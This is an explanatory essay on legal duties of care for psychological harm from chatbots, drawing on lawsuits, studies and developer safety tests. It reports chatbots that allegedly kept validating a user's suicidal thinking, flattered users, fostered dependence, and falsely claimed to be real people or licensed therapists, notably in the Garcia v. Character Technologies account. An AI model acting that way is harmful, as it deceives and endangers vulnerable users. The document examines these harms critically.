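# Legal duty of care for psychological harm from companion and general chatbots

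## What a duty of care is, and the legal routes to one

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to another person. Drivers owe one to pedestrians, and doctors owe one to their patients. Courts, legislatures and regulators in several countries are now deciding whether AI chatbot companies owe their users a duty of care for psychological harm. This means injury to mental health, from dependence and delusion to diagnosable illness and suicide. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services (2026) cites a survey in which around half of American adults and 64% of teenagers used chatbots, and says many users turn to them for emotional or mental health support. American state legislatures considered around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law.

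Suppose a university student starts using ChatGPT, a general chatbot that OpenAI sells for many purposes, for help with homework. Over some months she begins to discuss her worries with it, and eventually the conversations last most of the night. The replies are warm and agree with nearly everything she writes. She sees less of her friends and stops going to classes, and a psychiatrist eventually diagnoses severe depression. This invented case is loosely based on the allegations in a California lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), by the law firm McGuireWoods, summarises the lawsuit. The invented student survives, which makes her legal position harder in one important way.

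She could sue OpenAI herself, and her parents might try to sue over their own distress. A state attorney general, a data protection authority or an online safety regulator might take action against the practice that harmed her, whether or not she complains.

### The four elements of negligence

Negligence is the branch of law built most directly on the duty of care. A claimant has to prove a duty, a breach of it, causation and damage. (Some courts count three elements by running the last two together.)

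Judges decide whether a duty exists largely from how foreseeable the harm was and what relationship the parties had. They also find a duty more readily where the defendant created a danger than where it merely failed to step in. The student has a strong argument on foreseeability. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's figures that users have more than a million conversations a week with ChatGPT that involve suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI can more easily dispute the relationship, by arguing that it supplied a general tool and never undertook to look after her state of mind. That argument would carry some weight in England because, according to *Counsel*, a magazine for barristers, the scope of a chatbot provider's duty depends heavily on what the provider says the product can do. The fullest guide to English law on this subject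 is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a 2026 statement by a group of lawyers that does not bind courts. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, the statement concludes that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they could not foresee. But A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that, under the same statement, software updates could support an assumed duty on the part of an application developer. OpenAI is both kinds of developer, since it trains the model and also runs and updates the app that the student opens every night.

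A company breaches its duty when it takes less care than a reasonable company would have taken. Shamblin's parents allege that OpenAI collected extensive data on their son's suicidal thinking while ChatGPT kept validating it, and that safer designs, such as ending the conversation or escalating it to crisis help, were feasible. The student may have no single alarming reply to show a court. Fraser and colleagues point out that dependence and the erosion of other relationships can emerge gradually from patterns over time, and rarely come from single messages. A company could check every reply, find nothing wrong, and still miss the harm to her. The law has not settled whether reasonable care includes wellbeing evaluation, which measures how weeks or months of use affect people's mental health, relationships and dependence. This is partly because the industry has no settled practice for a court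 to compare a defendant with.

Causation will probably decide many of these cases. California's test is whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm, and Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects the negligence claims against OpenAI to depend on it. The student may have been getting depressed before she first confided in ChatGPT, and the depression may have led her to use it. Her chat logs preserve every exchange, which is far better evidence than most claimants have, but they cannot show how she would have fared without the chatbot. Studies that follow groups of users can help a court judge whether heavy use does harm in general, but the court would still have to decide whether it harmed her.

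Damage means a loss that the law recognises. Severe depression that leads to medical bills and a lost year of study qualifies much more easily than loneliness or emotional reliance. Emotional reliance means an attachment to a chatbot that displaces other relationships, obligations or wellbeing. An English court would want evidence of a recognised psychiatric illness.

### Why mental injury alone is harder to recover for

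The student survived without physical injury, which makes it harder for her to recover damages. Courts have long allowed damages for distress that accompanies a physical injury and resisted claims for distress alone. In *Norfolk & Western Railway Co. v. Ayers* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court held that six railway workers with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, could recover for their fear of developing cancer. In an earlier case, a pipefitter with heavy exposure to asbestos but no sign of disease had recovered nothing. A family that sues over a suicide mostly avoids this obstacle because there has been a death.

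In *Hedgepeth v. Whitman Walker Clinic* (2011), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals set out three reasons judges have given for their reluctance to impose liability for mental distress: people might bring invented or trivial claims, mental injury is difficult to prove or disprove, and liability might have no natural limit. Behind these reasons lay a view of ordinary life, expressed by a court in 1939, that society needs "the privilege of being careless whether we inflict mental distress on our neighbors".

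Proof is much less of a concern now that medicine has improved, as the District of Columbia court acknowledged in 1990. Other courts have kept the old rules. *The Future of Emotional Harm* (2015) describes a Kansas man who lost his case even though nobody disputed his emotional harm, because the court did not accept his symptoms, which included vomiting, as physical injury.

The fear of unlimited claims has lasted longer. Rabin (2009), in *Emotional Distress in Tort Law*, distinguishes "floodgates", an endless series of similar lawsuits, from "crushing liability", a total so large that it uses up the money needed for the worst injured. Chatbots raise both concerns. The million conversations a week help the student to prove foreseeability, but OpenAI could equally use them as evidence that no court could contain the claims.

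To limit liability, courts first required a physical impact, however slight (surgical gauze left in a patient's body was enough). Later, courts in many places required only that the claimant had been in immediate danger of physical harm. These tests suit a near miss on the road but are a poor fit for a slow decline in mental health. Rabin likens the claims that courts accept to a dagger thrust into the victim's emotional stability, and observes that how long the distress lasts normally affects the amount of damages, not whether the defendant is liable.

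Alan Carlisle's case closely resembles the student's. He was a train dispatcher whose workload grew over the years, and he had a nervous breakdown after working 12- to 15-hour shifts for weeks at a time. Medical experts testified that job strain had at least partly caused it, and a jury awarded him $386,500. In *Consol. Rail Corp. v. Gottshall* (1994), which also decided a co-worker's case, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment he had won.

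The student's best argument is probably an exception to these limits. In *Hedgepeth*, a clinic wrongly told a man that he was HIV positive. He believed it for five years and was severely depressed for part of that time, but he was never in physical danger. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals let his claim proceed. It held that a defendant has a duty to avoid causing serious emotional distress if it has taken on care for the claimant's emotional wellbeing, or if their relationship necessarily involves that wellbeing. In either case, carelessness must be especially likely to cause serious distress. Dobbs's *Undertakings and Special Relationships in Claims for Negligent Infliction of Emotional Distress* argues for the same approach, because barriers that may be justified between strangers make no sense between parties in such a relationship. Many of the chatbot suits are in California,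 which applies the ordinary elements of negligence to a "direct victim", someone to whom the defendant owed a duty by law, by undertaking or through a special relationship (*Recovery for Emotional Distress*).

The District of Columbia judges were comfortable with their exception because requiring a relationship limits liability to identifiable people. That limit is less reassuring for a product with hundreds of millions of account holders, all of them identifiable. Courts would have to rely mainly on the requirements of serious distress and proof of causation to limit claims.

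Her parents have a weaker claim. In California, a person who sues for distress at someone else's injury must be closely related to the victim, have been present and aware of the injury as it happened, and have suffered serious distress. The UK Supreme Court set a stricter rule in *Paul and another v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (2024). By six to one, it refused claims by people who had seen close relatives die, or had come upon them just after death, from conditions that doctors had allegedly failed to diagnose or treat. The majority held that relatives can recover for witnessing an accident, but that disease may develop over days, months or years with no comparable event. The dissenting judge objected that this rules out nearly every such claim in medical cases. The ruling concerned doctors, but a mother who watches her daughter withdraw over a winter has not witnessed an accident either.

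### The routes, and who enforces each

Negligence and strict product liability are both private claims, which an injured person or a bereaved family brings after the harm. Strict product liability makes a company pay for harm from a defective product without proof that it was careless. The defect may lie in the design or in a failure to warn. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that plaintiffs suing over companion-like chatbots typically plead both kinds of defect together with negligence. Shamblin's parents, for instance, say that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect and that OpenAI gave no adequate warning of psychological dependency. Courts have usually treated software as a service, which falls outside product liability, though an early ruling against Character Technologies has begun to change this. In England, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, strict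 liability applies only where a company builds the AI into a tangible product. In American lawsuits, a company may also have to disclose its internal research on users during discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents.

Consumer protection law prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In the United States, the main enforcers are state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission. They can generally act on a misleading safety claim without proving that it made any particular person ill, so they avoid the student's hardest problem, proving causation. In principle they can act before anyone is injured, although complaints and publicised deaths often prompt them. Penalties usually go to the state, so the student might receive nothing. Some statutes also allow private suits. Shamblin's parents use California's unfair competition law to argue that ChatGPT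 in effect practises psychotherapy without a licence.

Data protection law controls how companies collect and use personal information, and the student has told ChatGPT a great deal about her health. In the European Union, national authorities enforce it, and individuals can also claim compensation in court. Even before any harm occurs, a company must have a legal basis for using the data and must assess high-risk uses in advance. An authority can fine the company or order it to stop using the data without showing that anyone became ill. The student's depression would matter only so far as it is connected to the handling of her data. The United States has no general federal law of this kind.

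A risk-assessment duty is a statutory obligation, enforced by a regulator, to identify, record and reduce a service's risks, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Australia's code for online services, which industry drafted and the country's eSafety Commissioner approves and enforces, requires providers of generative AI to assess the risk that their systems will produce restricted material, such as content about self-harm. Providers that don't comply can face penalties of up to 49.9 million Australian dollars. This route applies earliest, but it might still not protect the student, because the Australian assessment concerns harmful content and a chatbot can deepen someone's dependence without producing any. Fraser and colleagues otherwise admire the code but want it to cover harmful relationships as well.

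### Companion and general chatbots

A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, is one that a company designs or markets to sustain a social or emotional relationship with the user. Legislators worried about such relationships have tended to define the products they regulate by purpose, so whether ChatGPT is covered depends on small differences in wording. New York's law exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical assistance, while California's exempts those "used only for" such purposes. According to Fraser and colleagues, California's law appears to cover ChatGPT, but New York's may not.

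The student would not have noticed crossing any such boundary, because she first used the app for homework and later confided in the same app. People often come to a chatbot for practical help and only later rely on it for emotional support.

No statutory definition stops a plaintiff from suing in negligence, but the distinction between companion and general chatbots still matters under the relationship test. A company that markets its chatbot as a friend can hardly deny that its customers' emotional wellbeing is involved. One that markets an assistant can deny it more easily, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made that harder when he announced that ChatGPT could "act like a friend" for users who want it to.

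### Five questions for every case

The routes differ enough that a win under one may say little about another. Five questions make them comparable:

1. Who owes the duty? It could be the developer of the model, the company that runs the app, or even a platform that distributes models, as in Australia.
2. What triggers it? For some laws the trigger is an injury or a misleading claim; for others, offering the service is enough.
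3. Must anyone measure effects over time? A company might have to test single replies, or assess its risks before launch, and never have to follow a user from one month to the next.
4. What does a breach cost, and who receives the money? An order to change or withdraw the product may cost a company more than a fine.
5. What defence or exemption is available? The company may argue that its chatbot is a service and not a product, that the user was already ill, or that the statute does not cover general chatbots.

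## How lasting psychological effects of chatbots are measured

To find out whether months of ChatGPT use harm people like the invented student, researchers have to follow such people for months. At the start, they record a baseline of how lonely or depressed the participants are and how much they see of other people, then they ask the same questions again at intervals. The questions come from validated scales, which are questionnaires that earlier researchers have checked for reliability. Common ones are the UCLA scale for loneliness and the Lubben scale for contact with family and friends. Scales for dependence on a chatbot are newer and less well tested.

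Researchers need a comparison group, because students get lonelier in winter and more anxious before exams whether or not they use a chatbot. Ideally, they assign people to the groups at random, so that the groups differ only by chance at the start. They should check on everyone again after use stops, since distress that fades within a week is a much smaller injury than distress that lasts a year.

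Studies need to report results for vulnerable users separately, because an average effect of zero could mean that a chatbot does nothing, or that it helps most people slightly and harms a few badly. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the link between companion use and better wellbeing was strongest among very lonely people. It also cites research linking intensive companion use, combined with weak human support, to lower wellbeing. Associations can also differ in direction within one group. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, found that people who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, but that among the users, the more dependent ones were lonelier.

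Developers' pre-release tests are usually much quicker. Testers send the model a prepared message or conversation, and a clinician or a second AI model grades the reply against the company's rules. This is a sensible way to catch a reply that encourages self-harm, but it cannot detect harm that builds up through replies that are each acceptable, as the student's did.

### The 2025 ChatGPT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) comes much closer to a wellbeing evaluation. Most of the researchers were at the MIT Media Lab, and four worked for OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a subject (a personal topic each day, an impersonal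 one, or whatever the participant liked). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which means compulsive use with bad consequences.

The differences between the randomised groups were small. People who used either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. The largest of these effects was on dependence, where the engaging voice had a coefficient of −0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who discussed personal topics were a little lonelier than those who chose their own (0.03, on a scale from 1 to 4) but also a little less dependent (−0.06). The researchers adjusted these comparisons for daily time spent with the chatbot, which can distort a randomised result if the treatment changes that time. Here, the voices made people talk for longer, about six minutes a day with the engaging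 voice compared with a little over four by text.

The finding plaintiffs would most like to use is a correlation. Fang and colleagues found that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after adjusting for their earlier scores. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, and they are clear that they can't establish that it caused these outcomes. A breakup during the study, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT.

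The researchers also acknowledge a larger limitation, that every participant used a chatbot. On average, loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the month, but the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the reason. They first measured dependence after a week of use, so it had no true baseline. Even "heavy" use in the trial was light compared with use in the lawsuits. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to ChatGPT all night. It also used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since superseded.

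### Newer trials and a year-long cohort

A later British experiment came closer to isolating the quality that worries people about companion chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, adjusted the internal calculations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and acting eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version and to conversations about either emotional matters or politics. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

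The warmer versions produced more attachment. When conversations ended, people who used them reported about six points more sadness on a 100-point scale than people who used the colder ones. They also became keener to seek AI companionship in future. Yet standard scales for depression, anxiety and wellbeing showed no difference in emotional health between the two groups (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), so a large average effect in either direction is unlikely at this level of use. People who discussed their feelings finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations). Compared with a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the politics group had improved and the group that discussed feelings had stayed about the same, though the researchers had not randomised people between the two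 studies.

A smaller trial, summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), also found no average harm. Researchers assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or to play word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on participants' loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

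These trials give people a chatbot to use for a few weeks, a design that becomes less informative as more people already use one. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took AI assistants away instead. They randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 sites. The two-week group became less lonely relative to the one-day group, by about 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Some described asking relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI.

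This result is directly relevant to general chatbots, because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. The student was using it for homework before she ever confided in it, and the result suggests that the homework use alone might have left her with somewhat less company. People who had held an account for longer benefited more from stopping, but the benefit was unrelated to how many minutes a day they had used ChatGPT, which doesn't fit well with the idea that heavy users are the ones at risk.

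These results call for caution, partly because participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, against 14% of the two-week group, and nearly a fifth of the two-week participants who stayed to the end had not kept to the break. The two-week group's general wellbeing and emotional state did not measurably change. Two weeks after everyone was free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was, if anything, larger (0.16 standard deviations). The two-week group said they were still using AI less, but their ChatGPT records showed no significant difference in use. It is therefore hard to tell whether the benefit outlasted the break or the break had partly continued.

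The best evidence here on effects over a year is *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, a companion service, and surveyed 439 of them again about twelve months later. People who kept up intense or intimate use tended to report lower wellbeing at the second survey, and this was mostly linked to spending less time with other people. These indirect associations were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 in standardised units. The researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later wellbeing in the same survey, so they can't show which came first.

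A serious problem is that 63% of the original participants did not complete the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Those who had used Character.AI most intensively at the start were less likely to return, so the study's evidence is weakest for the people a court would ask about. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction for dropout, but it can't fully account for differences that nobody measured.

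The results of long studies can also become outdated as companies change their chatbots. Zhao and colleagues finished their experiment in July 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6, and Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether Character.AI had changed its models during the year of their study. A company can fairly object that such results describe an old product. This objection is stronger against a regulator who wants to change the current product than against a claimant, who only needs evidence about the version she used.

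### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI has also estimated how common signs of distress are among its own users. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures can't be added together because some people fall into more than one category. The Decoder, a technology news site, calculated that with roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, the shares came to about 560,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for each of the others. By September 2026, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The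 same percentages would now mean at least 700,000 and 1.5 million people, but they date from the GPT-5 period and may have changed.

For rare events, small errors in detection make a big difference. Suppose that 1,500 of every million users (0.15%) really do express suicidal intent. A classifier that catches 80% of them finds 1,200. If it also wrongly flags just one in every thousand of the other users, it adds about 1,000 false alarms. The company would then report 0.22%, and nearly half of the people behind that number would be mistakes. In general:

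reported share = (true share × detection rate) + (share without the sign × false-alarm rate)

If the true share were 0.15%, a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate, which is acceptable for many purposes, would report 1.1%, more than seven times the true figure. A classifier that raised no false alarms but missed half the cases would report 0.075%. OpenAI says it tolerates some false positives to miss fewer real cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially. It published neither error rate with the estimates, so outsiders can't correct them.

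Even accurate figures would only count the users who show signs of distress in a given week, many of whom would have been distressed anyway. They would not track whether individual users get better or worse. The figures may support an argument that harm was foreseeable, but they are not evidence that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal.

### What developers test now

In the same announcement, OpenAI reported large improvements in ChatGPT's replies. An automated grader scored an updated GPT-5 at 97% compliance with the company's rules on more than a thousand difficult conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. For suicide and self-harm, the score rose from 77% to 91%. These scores look more precise than the judgement behind them, since clinicians who graded replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

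Chatbots handle risk less reliably in longer conversations. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single requests involving clear risk, but in only 86% of self-harm scenarios that ran over several turns. Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, examined chatbots that teenagers use for mental health support and also concluded that good single replies hid failures in longer exchanges. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 have since been superseded, so their scores are mainly useful for showing why the tests had to change.

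Newer tests look at whole conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, describes self-harm scenarios in which no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI also runs these scenarios with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. The company has said that this work currently covers self-harm and harm to others, so it leaves out dependence that develops slowly. However, the card includes an emotional reliance test for users under 18, on which Astra did better than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a later model, lists further mental health tests in which simulated users pressure the model.

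It also lists MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI built with more than 80 licensed experts because most earlier tests focused on emergencies. The benchmark's broader scope matters because the student might never have had an emergency.

Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 describes some regressions in how the model discussed suicide and self-harm, which the company says it largely dealt with by changing the model's instructions on claude.ai. In a later Anthropic report, Claude Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with Claude Mythos 5 on a broader set of safety tests that includes user wellbeing.

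OpenAI warns that its test cases are deliberately difficult and that error rates on them don't represent normal traffic, so these scores don't show how often chatbots cause harm. More fundamentally, each test measures a model's reply, and tests with simulated users can't measure lasting effects such as losing touch with friends. Most participants in Zhao and colleagues' experiment were asking for ordinary practical help, which a model could give while passing every test described here.

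### From a population to one person

A good trial can show that a chatbot, or a particular design, makes an outcome more common, and even a small increase matters when the product has many users. Kirk and colleagues found that over a month, 23% of their participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependency. They calculated that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. If that carried over to 100 million users, more than four million extra people would show it, and a regulator could reasonably want the design changed on that basis alone.

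Suppose the student had been in the trial, had used a warm version and had shown the pattern. The researchers' figures imply that about 25% of people with warm versions showed the pattern, against 21% of people with cold ones, so about 21 of every 25 affected people in the warm group would probably have shown it anyway. On these numbers alone, the chance that warmth caused the pattern in her case is about one in six. For people who had a warm version and also discussed emotional topics, compared with those who had neither, it rises to about one in three. A civil claimant normally has to show that her account is more likely than not, and group figures alone meet that standard only when exposure more than doubles the risk.

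One in six is strictly a minimum, because if warm versions protected some people from the pattern, they must have caused more cases than the net difference. Researchers can't tell how many from a trial that compares averages. The student also differs from the participants in ways that could greatly raise her risk, especially in how many hours she spent with the chatbot. Ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers assign people to months of all-night use, so the missing evidence will probably have to come from observing people who already use chatbots that way.

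American lawyers separate general causation, whether a product can cause a type of harm, from specific causation, whether it harmed this claimant. Research trials and cohort studies mostly help with general causation. To assess specific causation, a court would want to know when the student's mood changed relative to her use of ChatGPT, what else was happening in her life, and whether she improved after she stopped. Nobody recorded a baseline for her, so her lawyers would have to reconstruct one from attendance records, old messages to friends and her doctor's notes.

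## Garcia v. Character Technologies: a chatbot treated as a product

Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, in one of the first American cases about whether a chatbot company could be liable for a user's suicide. The case never reached trial. The account below is based on Garcia's allegations, as the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised them in its *Order* (2025). Judge Anne Conway, who wrote the order, had to treat them as true because the defendants had asked her to dismiss the case before either side had tested any evidence.

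### Sewell Setzer's use of Character.AI

Sewell was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app, then rated for ages 12 and over, let him talk to a wide range of characters made by the company and its users. The characters stuttered and typed filler such as "Uhm", and the app showed typing dots like those in messaging apps while they composed a reply. Many characters insisted they were real people. Sewell talked to one that presented itself as a licensed therapist, but mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and he wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them.

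Garcia says her son became addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his bedroom, left the basketball team and did worse in school. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder but did not know about Character.AI, and thought social media was to blame. In late February 2024 his parents took his phone away. He found it five days later, exchanged a few last messages with his favourite character, and died by suicide.

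Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had developed an earlier chatbot model at Google, which refused to release it to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left to start Character Technologies, and Google later supplied the company with cloud computing. In August 2024 the company announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed its technology and rehired both men.

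The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product, that they owed Sewell no duty, and that the First Amendment barred the whole case. In May 2025 Conway let all but one claim proceed. One of the groups representing Garcia called the decision "truly historic" in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025). The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, called it "extremely dangerous" for the AI industry. Both reactions go further than the ruling, which found Garcia's claims plausible enough to continue but made no finding that the app was defective or had harmed anyone.

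### Separating the design from the words

In Florida, strict product liability applies only to a "product". The rule Florida's courts follow does not define the word but gives examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), for example, a mother claimed a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. The court held that the game was not a product for this purpose because the alleged harm came from its ideas.

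Software can still cause harm in ways that have little to do with ideas. In 2022, a Florida trial court considered a claim that the ride-hailing app Lyft had distracted one of its drivers, who hit the plaintiff. The court treated the app as a product because the claim was about how the app worked. Judges have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. One in California thought Facebook was more like a service, while another allowed product liability claims about particular functions of social media platforms.

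Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI. Some of Garcia's complaints were about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others were about the app's design, including its lack of age checks, a reporting mechanism, and a way to exclude indecent material, and its use of characters with human mannerisms. Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

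This reasoning works well for age checks, because a company can check a user's age without looking at any conversation, and an effective check might have kept a 14-year-old off the app. It works less well for the mannerisms, since Sewell could have had similar conversations with a character that never typed "Uhm". At trial, Garcia would have needed evidence that the mannerisms deepened his attachment, separately from anything the characters told him.

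Goldman rejects the distinction altogether. He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that design choices are a form of expression. He adds that a missing age check cannot be a defect because the First Amendment forbids the government to require one online. That last argument became much weaker in June 2025, when the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites.

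His broader objection is stronger, because a language model's training shapes both its manner and what it writes. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user, shows up only in words. A court could preserve the distinction by asking whether the company could fix the alleged defect without suppressing any particular idea. Claims over missing age checks or session limits would pass this test, while a claim that a character should never have expressed a certain opinion would fail. Sycophancy is a harder case, but Kirk and colleagues' warmer and colder versions of one model suggest that a court could treat at least some aspects of tone as design. The invented student would need a court to accept that view, because age checks would not have helped an adult.

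### Duty, and the claim that failed

A defendant in Florida is not liable for someone's suicide unless it owed that person a duty. A defendant can acquire this duty by taking custody of the person, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia accepted that nobody had custody of Sewell and argued that the company's control over its chatbot was enough. Conway noted that Garcia had cited no authority for this argument.

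Conway found a duty on a different basis, Florida's rule that anyone whose activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" must take precautions if they can control the risk. Garcia's complaint repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew the dangers of Character.AI, and Conway held that they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing it. They therefore had a duty to reduce the risk or ensure that sufficient precautions were taken.

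This would help the student more than the test in *Hedgepeth*, the case of the wrong HIV result, because she would not have to show that OpenAI had undertaken to care for her emotional wellbeing. It applies to general chatbots as readily as to companion chatbots. But Conway discussed it only briefly and did not say which precautions would have been enough, and courts outside Florida need not follow her.

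The claims against Google depended on its involvement with Character Technologies. Conway allowed Garcia to argue that Google had supplied a component of a defective product and had knowingly helped Character Technologies distribute it. For the second claim, Garcia had to allege that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing. Conway accepted as sufficient the allegations that Google's own employees had researched the dangers of its models and warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's text. A company's research into harm can therefore help a plaintiff prove what the company knew.

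Conway's ruling on whether Google was a component supplier relied on allegations that Google had contributed technology to this particular product and provided computing services tailored to it. She said that using similar technology that Google had made publicly available would not make Google a component supplier. Goldman worries that any company that lets others build on its model could become strictly liable for what they make, but the ruling is narrower than that. He is more persuasive when he points out that Google might have shown later that someone had dealt with the concerns its employees raised in 2021.

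Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires extreme and outrageous conduct. She held that Florida courts typically expect offensive physical contact, and there had been none. Even if the conduct was outrageous, it was directed at Sewell, and Garcia was not present. Parents who were not present face the same obstacle in negligence claims.

Garcia did not have to allege as much for her other claims. For failure to warn, it was enough to allege that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers. Her consumer protection claim survived because she alleged that characters claimed to be real people and that Sewell believed them, though Conway observed that she had never specifically alleged that Sewell thought the therapist characters were licensed.

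### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The defendants' broadest argument relied on the right of Character.AI's users to receive what the characters write. Courts usually don't let a party assert other people's rights, but they are more lenient when sellers assert their customers' rights. The U.S. Supreme Court once let a beer vendor challenge a law that stopped young men from buying beer. Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position because the lawsuit threatened its users' access to the app, so she let it invoke their rights.

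Character Technologies still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants compared its characters to those in video games, but Judge Conway replied that they had not explained how the two were alike. The Supreme Court has protected games because they communicate ideas through features such as dialogue and plot, so the defendants needed to show that a chatbot's words are expressive too.

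Conway drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media. Barrett suggested that an algorithm is expressive when it carries out a person's decision to exclude a message. She wondered whether this is still true when the platform's owners leave that decision to a language model. Conway thought Character.AI looked more like the second situation and said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that its output was speech. The defendants could have raised the argument again once there was evidence about how the model worked.

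Goldman responds that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the sensible question is who is speaking. He suggests that the defendants avoided this question because it would be awkward to claim the words as their own here and then deny being the publisher in a defamation case. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the American free speech organisation FIRE, argues that the developers are speaking, because they make expressive choices when they train and fine-tune a model. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also argues that Conway was wrong.

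The critics are more persuasive on this point. The defendants were relying on readers' rights, and a reader can take an idea from a sentence no matter who or what wrote it. But protected speech can still lead to liability, as it does in defamation. In July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss a suit against Google over allegedly false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Deciding that a chatbot's output is speech would therefore not settle whether a company must pay for harm the output causes.

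Similar past lawsuits give the defence a stronger argument. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* points out that courts have rejected such claims against other media on First Amendment grounds for decades. Failed suits have blamed television (*Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System*, 1979), the game Dungeons & Dragons (*Watters v. TSR*, 1989), music by Tupac Shakur (*Davidson v. Time Warner*, 1997), and films and video games (*James v. Meow Media*, 2002). In *Zamora*, the court reasoned that unusually sensitive viewers should not limit what everyone else can watch.

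That reasoning assumes everyone receives the same work. A chatbot writes each reply for one person, using what that person has told it. Character.AI could have answered a distressed 14-year-old differently without changing its replies to anyone else. A chatbot company may also know far more about a user than a broadcaster knows about a viewer. In testimony to the U.S. Senate, Garcia (2025) described chatbot memory as capturing "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

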